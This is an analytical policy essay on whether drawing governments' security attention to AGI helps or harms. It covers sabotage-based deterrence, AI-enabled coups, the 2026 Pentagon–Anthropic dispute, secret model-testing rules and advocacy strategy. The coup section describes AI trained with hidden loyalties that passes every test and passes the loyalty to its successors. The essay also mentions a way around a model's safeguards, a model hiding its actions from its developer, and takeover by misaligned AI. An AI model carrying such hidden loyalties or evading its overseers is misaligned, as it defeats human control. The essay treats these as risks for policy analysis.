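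The 20% figure is the weak point. If an agreement with inspections could bring it below 10%, the same government should hold back. Nobody has shown that such inspections would work. Katzke and Futerman think they could because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary AI work, but the companies now closest to building superintelligence also run products with huge numbers of users, so the two may be hard to tell apart. If inspections can't be made reliable, whether the government should hold back depends on how likely loss of control is, and experts disagree widely about that.

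### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that states won't simply trust each other and propose that they threaten each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI. The paper argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, because the rival could dominate everyone if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expects this has less reason to start. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

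A state could respond to a threatening project in stages:

1. It spies on the developer's staff, devices and messages.
2. It sabotages the project secretly, for example by spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. It openly attacks the data center or its power supply with computer code.
4. It bombs the data center or the power plant.
5. It attacks many data centers, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

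The paper recommends that states make these stages clear to each other, build data centers far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody bombs a data center that only runs chatbots. It also recommends that states keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and compete by making chips and adopting AI.

The paper proposes a security strategy that opposes a government race. It argues that a US "Manhattan Project" in the desert would be easy to see from space and easy to attack, and that China wouldn't wait for it to finish. The paper also rejects a voluntary pause, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify compliance.

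The paper accepts much of the fourth step of the critics' argument. It warns that officials might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control if they feared a rival. For comparison, it reports that the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the first atomic test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state might also go ahead despite the threat, because giving up its project would leave it about as badly off as having the project destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat would still slow a determined rival, which would have to spend money and time on protection.

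It is also unclear when a state should attack. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, argues that states can't reliably see how close their rivals are to superintelligence. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, raises related doubts, including whether leaders would recognize the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line where AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough to respond. They add that vague threats can work too, since nobody has tested exactly how large a cyberattack would bring a US nuclear response. But to know that a rival had crossed their proposed line, a state would have to know what was happening inside the rival's most secret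 computers.

A mistake could start a war. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other for signs of a breakthrough and may misread them. He argues that nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could strike back after an attack, so neither gained by going first. MAIM, by contrast, depends on going first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from building superintelligence at all, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce it. This fairly answers someone who would otherwise race, but not someone who thinks states could avoid making such threats.

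The proposal also conflicts with the effort to protect AI companies, because the mildest forms of sabotage depend on the weak security that governments are trying to fix. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if companies became very good at keeping out hackers and spies, a state would have only missiles to use against a rival. They also expect deterrence to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do the same work without huge data centers, leaving fewer obvious targets.

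Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, stay roughly level in AI, and make their infrastructure harder to damage. He thinks this would be enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment when one side can take over. If he is right, states have less reason to race. If AI instead improves very suddenly, his plan would leave a state that had fallen behind with little protection beyond its rival's promise not to attack.

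## The case that security attention concentrates power and closes debate

Security attention could also do harm at home, even if no rival reacts to it. Critics make three independent claims: secrecy shuts experts, courts and voters out of decisions about AI, governments rarely give up security powers, and a few people in control of AGI could use it to seize power.

Leicht also argued for the claims about secrecy and permanence in the 2025 essay that warned of a self-fulfilling prophecy. A government with secret information can dismiss outside experts by saying they don't know what its systems can do. It can also declare a choice about risk a matter of national security, which leaves voters little way to judge it. Analysts need access to secret work to take part in the debate, and the government decides who gets it.

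Leicht calls the change "irreversible" because each part of it gains a defender: officials protect the secrets, companies their contracts, and the Pentagon its new budget line. US export controls, for example, survived after the main law behind them lapsed in 2001, because presidents kept them going under emergency powers until Congress passed a new law in 2018. But Congress cut back the NSA's powers over civilian computers only three years after Reagan's 1984 directive, so it is more accurate to call the change hard to reverse.

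### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI might make a coup easier. Coups have always needed many soldiers to obey and many officials to keep working, and either group can refuse. In August 1991 an attempted coup in Moscow collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. AI that could do the jobs of soldiers and officials would remove that check.

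The paper describes three ways this could happen. A president or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI project could train systems with a hidden loyalty, so that they pass every test, enter military service and later act for that person. If those systems helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than any opponent, until nobody could stop them.

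Nobody has shown that current models could run an army or a ministry without people, so this is an argument about AGI. Security attention could increase or reduce the danger. A classified project would have fewer people who could notice a hidden loyalty in the AI, and part of its purpose would be to keep the best AI from others. But the head of a private company could plant a hidden loyalty too, and a government that inspected the company would be more likely to find it. The effect depends largely on whether the people who inspect the AI and the people who control it answer to different bosses.

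### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

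In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI could do so much with data about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

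The Pentagon objected that a supplier should not have a veto over the armed forces. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to that use. The general point is serious, because if AI can concentrate power, a company whose unelected executives decide which military operations may use it also has a lot of power.

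On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The threats contradicted each other, because one implied that the company was a danger and the other that it was essential. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out where agencies depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and told companies that do business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defense.

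The Pentagon formally issued the label on March 3, under two laws that let it exclude risky suppliers. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law. OpenAI and Google accepted "all lawful purposes", though both say their deals respect the same two limits, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*. If the companies are right, the dispute was largely about who had the final say.

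### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California over one of the laws and in Washington over the other. The California case concerned a power Congress created because it worried in 2010 that the globalization of the technology industry had left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. The power covers the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The judge suspended the label in March and struck it down on August 27. She found that Anthropic was not such an adversary, that the law gave Hegseth no power over contractors' unrelated business, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism.

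The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. After the company showed that it had no way to reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government argued instead that a future version might be sabotaged. Two days after the memo's date, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract.

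In the Washington case, however, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the label by two votes to one on September 25. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the panel applied a 2018 law on the danger that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to do certain tasks, and that its motives don't matter. The judges also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract, not the company's speech. The California judge interpreted much the same events differently on that point.

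Judge Karen Henderson objected that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful terms that officials disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company, which could count as a risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed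 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

This episode is weak evidence that security attention shuts out the courts, because two courts examined the government's reasons in public. But the appeals court in Washington was slow and deferential. In April it refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, citing an "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

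The evidence is somewhat stronger for the claim that security powers are hard to give back. By late April the White House was looking for ways to let agencies use Anthropic's newest models, so this use of the power may not last. But the majority's reading of the 2018 law remains in force unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it, and any later administration could use that reading against any supplier.

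The ruling also creates a problem for people who worry about coups. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, and one way to do that is to train models to refuse to help with it. Under the majority's reasoning, a refusal built into a model can make its developer a supply chain risk. A developer could answer that a coup is never a "lawful use", but then the model would have to judge which orders were lawful, perhaps during a crisis and with only one side's account of the facts.

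### The June 12 order, GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Trump's June 2 order on model testing was voluntary and ruled out any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5, which was publicly available, and from Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes the company as saying that it therefore had to disable both models "for all our customers".

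Officials had first asked Anthropic to hold the models back, without success. They then learned, apparently from Amazon, of a way around Fable's safeguards that might let anyone use its hacking abilities. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's security systems were stronger, which could take a few weeks. Customers got the models back on July 1.

The bureau acted under its power to control exports of sensitive technology. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order could apply to foreign nationals who never left California. The 2018 export control law exempts such decisions from the usual rules on challenging an agency in court. A company can still sue on narrower grounds, such as a violation of the Constitution, but it would have trouble getting a judge to consider whether the danger was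 real.

The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 rather than ordering it to. On June 26 OpenAI announced the model but gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts. Because the government used no legal power, a court had nothing to review.

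The administration finished its voluntary framework for reviewing AI models by early August. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that it then told a handful of companies it would not publish the framework, and that some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing wouldn't know enough to take part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results of a review, or even whether one took place.

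Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

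| Action in 2026 | Legal power | Who could review it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology | No statute cited | A district court, which blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Label under the older supply chain law | Excluding suppliers that an "adversary" could use for sabotage | A district court, which struck it down |
| Label under the 2018 supply chain law | Excluding products that "any person" may manipulate | The D.C. Circuit, which upheld it |
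| June 12 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | Mainly the Commerce Department itself; courts on narrow grounds |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | None, only a request | Nobody |
| Unpublished framework | The June 2 order, which invokes no statute | A court can decide whether it may stay secret, but companies can't easily challenge its contents |

### Licensing without rules

Critics on the left and the right have called this a licensing system without rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

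Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* objects that the June 2 order never defines the "trusted partners" who get models early or limits how long their privileged access can last. It suggests that this suits the largest AI companies, which can negotiate with the White House in ways smaller ones can't. The Center for American Progress imagines the government secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, which would be a small version of the exclusive access that Davidson and his colleagues fear. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under a secret framework outsiders might not find out if it did.

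In the administration's defense, officials had good reason to believe the danger was real. Mythos had already shown that a model could find and exploit flaws in the software that banks and hospitals use, and a way around Fable's safeguards might have put similar abilities in anyone's hands. Congress had passed no law for stopping a release, but export controls were available and fast. Several critics accept part of this defense. The Center for American Progress allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and Transformer thinks governments should be able to block dangerous models, though it calls the administration's approach the "worst version" of licensing. The order lasted only 19 days, which fits the claim that it was an emergency measure.

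Outsiders still can't tell how much the administration's quarrel with Anthropic influenced the decision to make the company hold back a model. OpenAI was on better terms with the government and also had to hold back a model, so officials were probably responding at least partly to what the models could do. OpenAI got gentler treatment, but unlike Anthropic, it had agreed when officials asked. If the government published its criteria, people could check whether the two companies had met the same standard.

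Urgency is a fair defense of the June 12 order but a poor defense of keeping the framework secret months later. Officials may need to hide the test questions, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train models to pass. Those risks don't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it can take, or how a company can appeal. The framework is the strongest evidence from 2026 for the claim that security attention closes debate.

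### Security as an argument against regulation

Critics also accuse companies and politicians of using national security to argue for weaker rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules to win the AI race and plans to restore order after it has won. This makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules slow companies down a lot, and the extra speed adds more to security than the lost safety takes away.

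The article disputes all three assumptions. It notes that the performance gap between US and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. The narrowing gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because two models can score similarly on a test and still differ in how well they break into computers.

The article has better evidence that companies make the argument. OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could "undermine" national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models. In notes for his 2018 Senate testimony, Mark Zuckerberg warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. China may have made a similar trade-off in 2023, when it dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI but kept strict controls on content. But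 in 2025 Congress didn't pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, even though supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) discuss safety standards for military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed ways to measure the risks of nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate a risk and public institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of life.

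AI has no agreed limit of this kind. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety groups have filled the gap themselves, using talk of an arms race and extinction. They accuse these organizations of "safety revisionism", which means loosening the meaning of engineering terms such as "safety case" (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use). The armed forces can then adopt AI that would fail the older standards.

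The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports only half of this argument. In his January memo, Hegseth put the "any lawful use" rule under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", and the pressure to move fast did count against a warning about reliability. But the warning came from an AI company, and government officials overruled it. In the same year, officials used national security to justify testing models before release. Officials can therefore use national security to justify stricter or looser rules, depending on which danger they have in mind.

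### Safeguards

Publishing criteria would do the most to address the complaint about secrecy. In August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The framework could take the same form. People outside the agencies that run the tests would also have to see any classified part, and Congress could assign this to inspectors with security clearances.

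The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test models and perhaps license them. The authority would also need staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is supposed to help design the June order's tests, has lost a third of its employees under Trump.

To keep emergency powers from becoming permanent, Congress could pass a law that lets the president restrict a model only for a limited time. The Center for American Progress suggests that such a law require disclosure and allow courts to review a restriction and Congress to overturn it. An expiry date would help, but it might take years to end the power. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave the government a temporary power to demand business records, and the NSA used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress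 kept renewing the power and let it lapse only in 2020.

Published criteria and expiry dates would offer less protection against a seizure of power, because someone attempting a coup would ignore them. To make a coup harder to carry out, Davidson and his colleagues recommend that auditors check models for hidden loyalties, that several institutions have access to the most capable systems, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one independent supplier. NSPM-11 already directs security agencies to buy from several companies. It also bans suppliers from switching off systems that military forces depend on. The ban protects soldiers in battle, but it would also remove one way to stop a leader who misused those systems.

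Congress could settle part of this by listing orders that any military AI must refuse, such as an order to detain legislators or stop an election. Developers could then build in those refusals without risking being labeled a supply chain risk, because the law would require them. The law would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

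## How the effect depends on message, audience and timing

Two campaigns can both get a government to pay attention to AGI but have opposite effects. Suppose one analyst tells a general that China may build AGI within three years and that whoever owns it will win every later war. Another tells the head of CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, that an American model has learned to hide its actions from its developer. The two campaigns would score the same on a count of briefings, but the general will probably ask for more chips and the head of CAISI for more access to models.

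A campaign can help or harm, depending on whether it convinces officials that AGI is powerful or that it is dangerous, which office they work in, and what has already happened by the time they hear the message.

### Power or danger

It is hard to persuade governments that AGI is a hazard without also persuading them that it is an asset, since AGI would be dangerous largely because it would be powerful. Anthropic's warning about Mythos, for example, made some officials want the model for their own agencies.

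A few experiments have tested how the framing of AI changes people's views. The most relevant is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey of the US public published in January 2019. Every respondent read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some also read one of three short news articles, which the researchers assigned at random:

- One quoted a National Security Council official and argued that the US should invest heavily to stay ahead.
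- One warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- One gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated how much they agreed that the US should invest more in military AI even if this worsened the race, and that it should cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. Only the article quoting Musk clearly changed their views, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. The call to stay ahead had little effect, perhaps because everyone had already read that a race was under way. The appeal to common humanity also had little effect, which is discouraging for people who hope such appeals will prevent a race.

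Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested politicians instead. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office got a story, expert information or, as a control, only background on the think tank. The messages stressed either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff (2024) explain in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that one story was about growing competition between the US and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

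Compared with the control, expert information made state legislators 28% more likely to engage, and stories made them 34% more likely. Messages about competition and messages about ethics worked equally well. This is evidence against a common belief in Washington, which Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described to Transformer in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." But the experiment measured clicks and webinar sign-ups, so it shows what gets legislators' attention, not what they then want to do. It also tested only state legislators, who have little to do with defense.

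Framing can matter more when it describes a weapon as protective. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a 2015 experiment in which 61% of Americans supported autonomous weapons when told the weapons would protect US soldiers and work better than the alternatives. Support was 41% when people were told the weapons were for attack and worked no better. Because the descriptions differed in both purpose and effectiveness, the experiment can't isolate the effect of mentioning protection.

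An official can find public support for either competition or restraint on AI, depending on the poll question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. People can hold both views. In GovAI's survey, support for military investment and support for cooperation were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05.

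None of these studies included national security officials or questions about AGI. They suggest that a warning about the race itself can reduce support for racing, but they are not evidence that it would have that effect on a defense secretary.

### Which office hears the message

Security institutions tend to take up the part of a problem that looks like their existing work, as they did with AIDS and climate change. The table applies this pattern to AGI. These are tendencies, and a determined official can depart from them.

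| Office | What it would probably take up | What it might neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Military command | Rivals' AI, and uses of AI in combat | Loss of control over systems built at home |
| Intelligence agency | Foreign projects, theft of model weights | Fixing flaws that it could exploit itself |
| Treasury | Attacks on banks and the payment system | Dangers with no obvious financial victim |
| Standards body | Tests for dangerous abilities | Enforcement, since it usually has no power to stop a release |
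| Legislature | Public rules, budgets, limits on the president | Fast decisions and technical detail |

Pete Hegseth was one exception, since he reportedly wanted a stronger order on model testing. The Treasury was also a surprisingly useful audience, because Scott Bessent was already negotiating with China on trade and could discuss AI as well.

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research center Constellation, argues that more expertise would do the most good in the White House, which sets strategy, and the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI and the bureau that runs export controls. He also wants Congress to create a joint committee on AGI that would last about two years and have its own staff and the power to summon company leaders. Its members would have different politics, so it would be harder for one person to gain power by using what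 the committee learned.

Marsh concedes that adding experts to the executive branch could backfire by helping a president take control of the AI industry. He considers this a minor drawback because he thinks the United States is fairly resistant to coups and that company leaders acting in secret are the larger danger. The drawback looks more serious than he allows because the administration acquired expertise and used it under a 2026 testing framework whose rules it did not publish. That is also a reason to brief Congress along with the White House.

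### Before or after the shock

An early warning leaves more time to prepare, but officials have less evidence to check it against. JASON could dismiss fears of superintelligence in 2017 because no system came close to justifying them. After Mythos, officials could see what a model did. An early message about power may also start a race before any rival has thought of one.

The kind of event that gets officials' attention also affects what they do next. Sputnik and DeepSeek's 2025 model were rivals' achievements, and US politicians cited both as reasons to go faster. But after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the government's new task force asked for a study of "model control". Officials will probably take warnings about loss of control more seriously after an accident at home than after a Chinese breakthrough.

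Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. He expects that a US president will one day panic about AI, and he wants a workable plan to be part of public debate by then, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*. This is close to Kingdon's advice to have a proposal ready before the policy window opens.

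Waiting for the panic is risky, though, because an agreement that governments could verify today might be much harder to verify in five years. Marsh points out that China is building up its own chip industry and that the world has more AI chips every year, so inspectors would find it harder to locate them all.

### A break-even calculation

A simple illustrative model shows how these conditions combine. Suppose added attention goes to protection with probability *q*, bringing a benefit *B*, and otherwise goes to racing, causing a harm *C*. The expected effect is *qB* − (1 − *q*)*C*, which is positive when *q* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*).

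If *B* is 3 and *C* is 1, attention helps on average when *q* is above 25%, but if *B* is 1 and *C* is 3, *q* has to be above 75%. When *q* is 50%, the expected effect is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Two people can therefore agree about how a government will probably behave and still disagree about whether to approach it, because they assign different values to *B* and *C*.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that officials would have taken up AGI without the advocate. The advocate then makes a difference in only 20% of cases, so an effect of +1 shrinks to +0.2 and an effect of −1 to −0.2. This makes the expected effect smaller but doesn't change its sign, so "it would have happened anyway" is a poor excuse for a campaign that is likely to do harm.

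The sign of the advocate's effect can change if the advocate also influences what the attention goes to. Take the unfavorable case, where *B* is 1, *C* is 3 and *q* is 50%. Without the advocate, the expected effect is 80% of −1, or −0.8. Suppose the advocate makes attention certain but also raises *q* to 60%. The expected effect is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6. The attention is still harmful on balance, but the advocate has improved the result by 0.2. In this example, the advocate does some good by raising *q* by anything more than five percentage points.

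The effect also depends on timing. If an advocate gets a government's attention two years earlier, the government might get inspections working while there are fewer chips to count, or it might race to build AGI for two more years.

Real governments do some of both, so it may be more realistic to treat *q* as the share of effort that goes to protection. Protection and racing also overlap, because a rival may see better security for model weights as preparation for a race. There are too few historical cases to estimate *q*, but the model is still useful for identifying what people need to argue about.

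### Information hazards and the unilateralist's curse

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that he and his colleagues had become aware of biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy the weapons were to make. The information was already public, but the warnings drew attention to it.

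Telling a leader that a few months' lead in AGI could decide a war might do the same. Even if the claim is true, it could do harm if the leader had not already thought of it. This was a stronger reason for silence in 2016 than it is now, when presidents discuss superintelligence in public. Some details are still dangerous to share, such as which research secrets would most help a rival catch up.

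Even when everyone is careful, harmful information can get out because only one person has to misjudge it and publish. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten groups are independently deciding whether to tell officials something that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that it should speak. The chance that all ten stay quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one speaks is about 65%.

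One remedy is for groups to consult each other and speak only if most of them agree. If six of the ten had to agree, and their errors were independent, the chance of a mistake would fall to about one in 6,800. The real chance would be higher, since people who work on AGI read the same essays and can all make the same mistake. Majority rule also wouldn't restrain people who don't want to take part.

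The main reply to the case for silence is that companies seeking contracts and commissioners who want a Manhattan Project will talk to officials whatever cautious groups decide. If only those who want a race speak, officials will hear about AGI's power but not its danger, and *q* will fall. Mark Beall made a similar complaint about the people who kept quiet in Washington. The reply is strong only when others have already revealed the information.

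### The AI Futures Project's plans

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has compared what governments might do once they take AGI seriously. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or in a few people holding power permanently. According to tportal, Vice President Vance read it and said it worried him. In July 2026 the group published a recommendation, *AI 2040*, which it calls Plan A.

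In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. They verify compliance by declaring their chips, inspecting each other's data centers and publishing nearly all their AI research. If the agreement collapses, each country can destroy the computing power the other has built since the agreement began. This is meant to put both sides back roughly where they started.

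Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, estimated how Plan A and its alternatives would turn out, and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports his figures. The last column gives the range of the authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down and verify it | 72% | 3–15% |
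| B | The US sabotages China's AI and spends its larger lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US regulates at home, without sabotage | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

Another option, Plan S, is to halt frontier AI for at least several years. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

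Marsh, whose views most of the group's staff tentatively share, worries that a government set on beating China would have no good way out of the race. It could try to impose its will on China, hand control to AI systems it doesn't fully trust, or seek a deal later, when verification would be harder. Marsh also shares the fears that China might attack first and that a race would concentrate power.

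Yet the group ranks Plan B above leaving companies to race, provided the government actually uses its lead for safety. The group warns that Plan B could easily turn into sabotage without any slowdown, which would keep the dangers of Plan D and add a greater risk of war.

The ranking also depends on how dangerous one thinks the companies are by themselves. Suppose, as Lifland does, that the chance of avoiding a takeover is 25% if the government does nothing. A deal would add 47 percentage points, and a reckless government race that lowered the chance to 15% would subtract 10. Attention would then help on balance if *q* were above 10/57, or about 18%. For someone who thinks the companies have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, protection could add at most 10 points, and a government race that lowered the chance to 60% would subtract 30, so *q* would have to be above 75%. People who are pessimistic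 about AI companies therefore have more reason to involve the government than optimists do.

### The charge that warnings backfired

Critics say that AI safety advocates have already sped up AGI by warning about it. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about superintelligence, had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Elon Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they feared what Google would do with AGI. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety.

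There is strong evidence that the warnings helped inspire these companies, and moderate evidence that they made powerful AI arrive sooner, since OpenAI's release of ChatGPT set off a rush of investment. But Google was already spending heavily on AI, and some company would probably have built large language models within a few years anyway.

Advocates gave these warnings mostly to Silicon Valley because they assumed that a government convinced of AI's power would develop it for the military. The warnings therefore reached engineers and investors, who could build the technology themselves. One person who has long followed the debate now regrets this choice and thinks security officials might have been a safer audience, because they are used to thinking about adversaries and have no culture of moving fast and breaking things, but grants that this isn't obvious. The Manhattan Project is a strong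 counterexample.

The charge is weaker when it concerns governments, since private investors have paid for most of the progress so far. It also depends on comparing the present with a world in which fewer people had thought about AGI. The AI Futures Project accepts that a warning can encourage a race, but starts from a world in which companies are already close to building AGI, and staying quiet now wouldn't undo their progress. So even if the charge is entirely right about 2015, it may not be a good reason for silence in 2026.

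### What advocates can do once a government is attentive

Once officials are paying attention, another general warning adds little, but advocates can still influence what they focus on. Marsh is most confident that preparing for a deal would help. He recommends a register of AI chips' locations and owners, and equipment that would let a data center run existing models but not train new ones. Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first such equipment would cost less than $10 billion, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Monitoring would then add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center. None of this commits a government to slowing down, so even officials who want to race could agree to it as insurance.

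Other popular proposals could help or harm. Marsh thinks that securing data centers against foreign states would greatly reduce theft, but would also make it easier for a company to hide a dangerous jump in AI progress. Better security would also give companies more reason to rush ahead, because they would be less worried about rivals stealing their models. Export controls and other measures that strengthen the US position might persuade China to negotiate, or might convince the United States that it doesn't need a deal. The outcome depends on which country is more reluctant to begin with.

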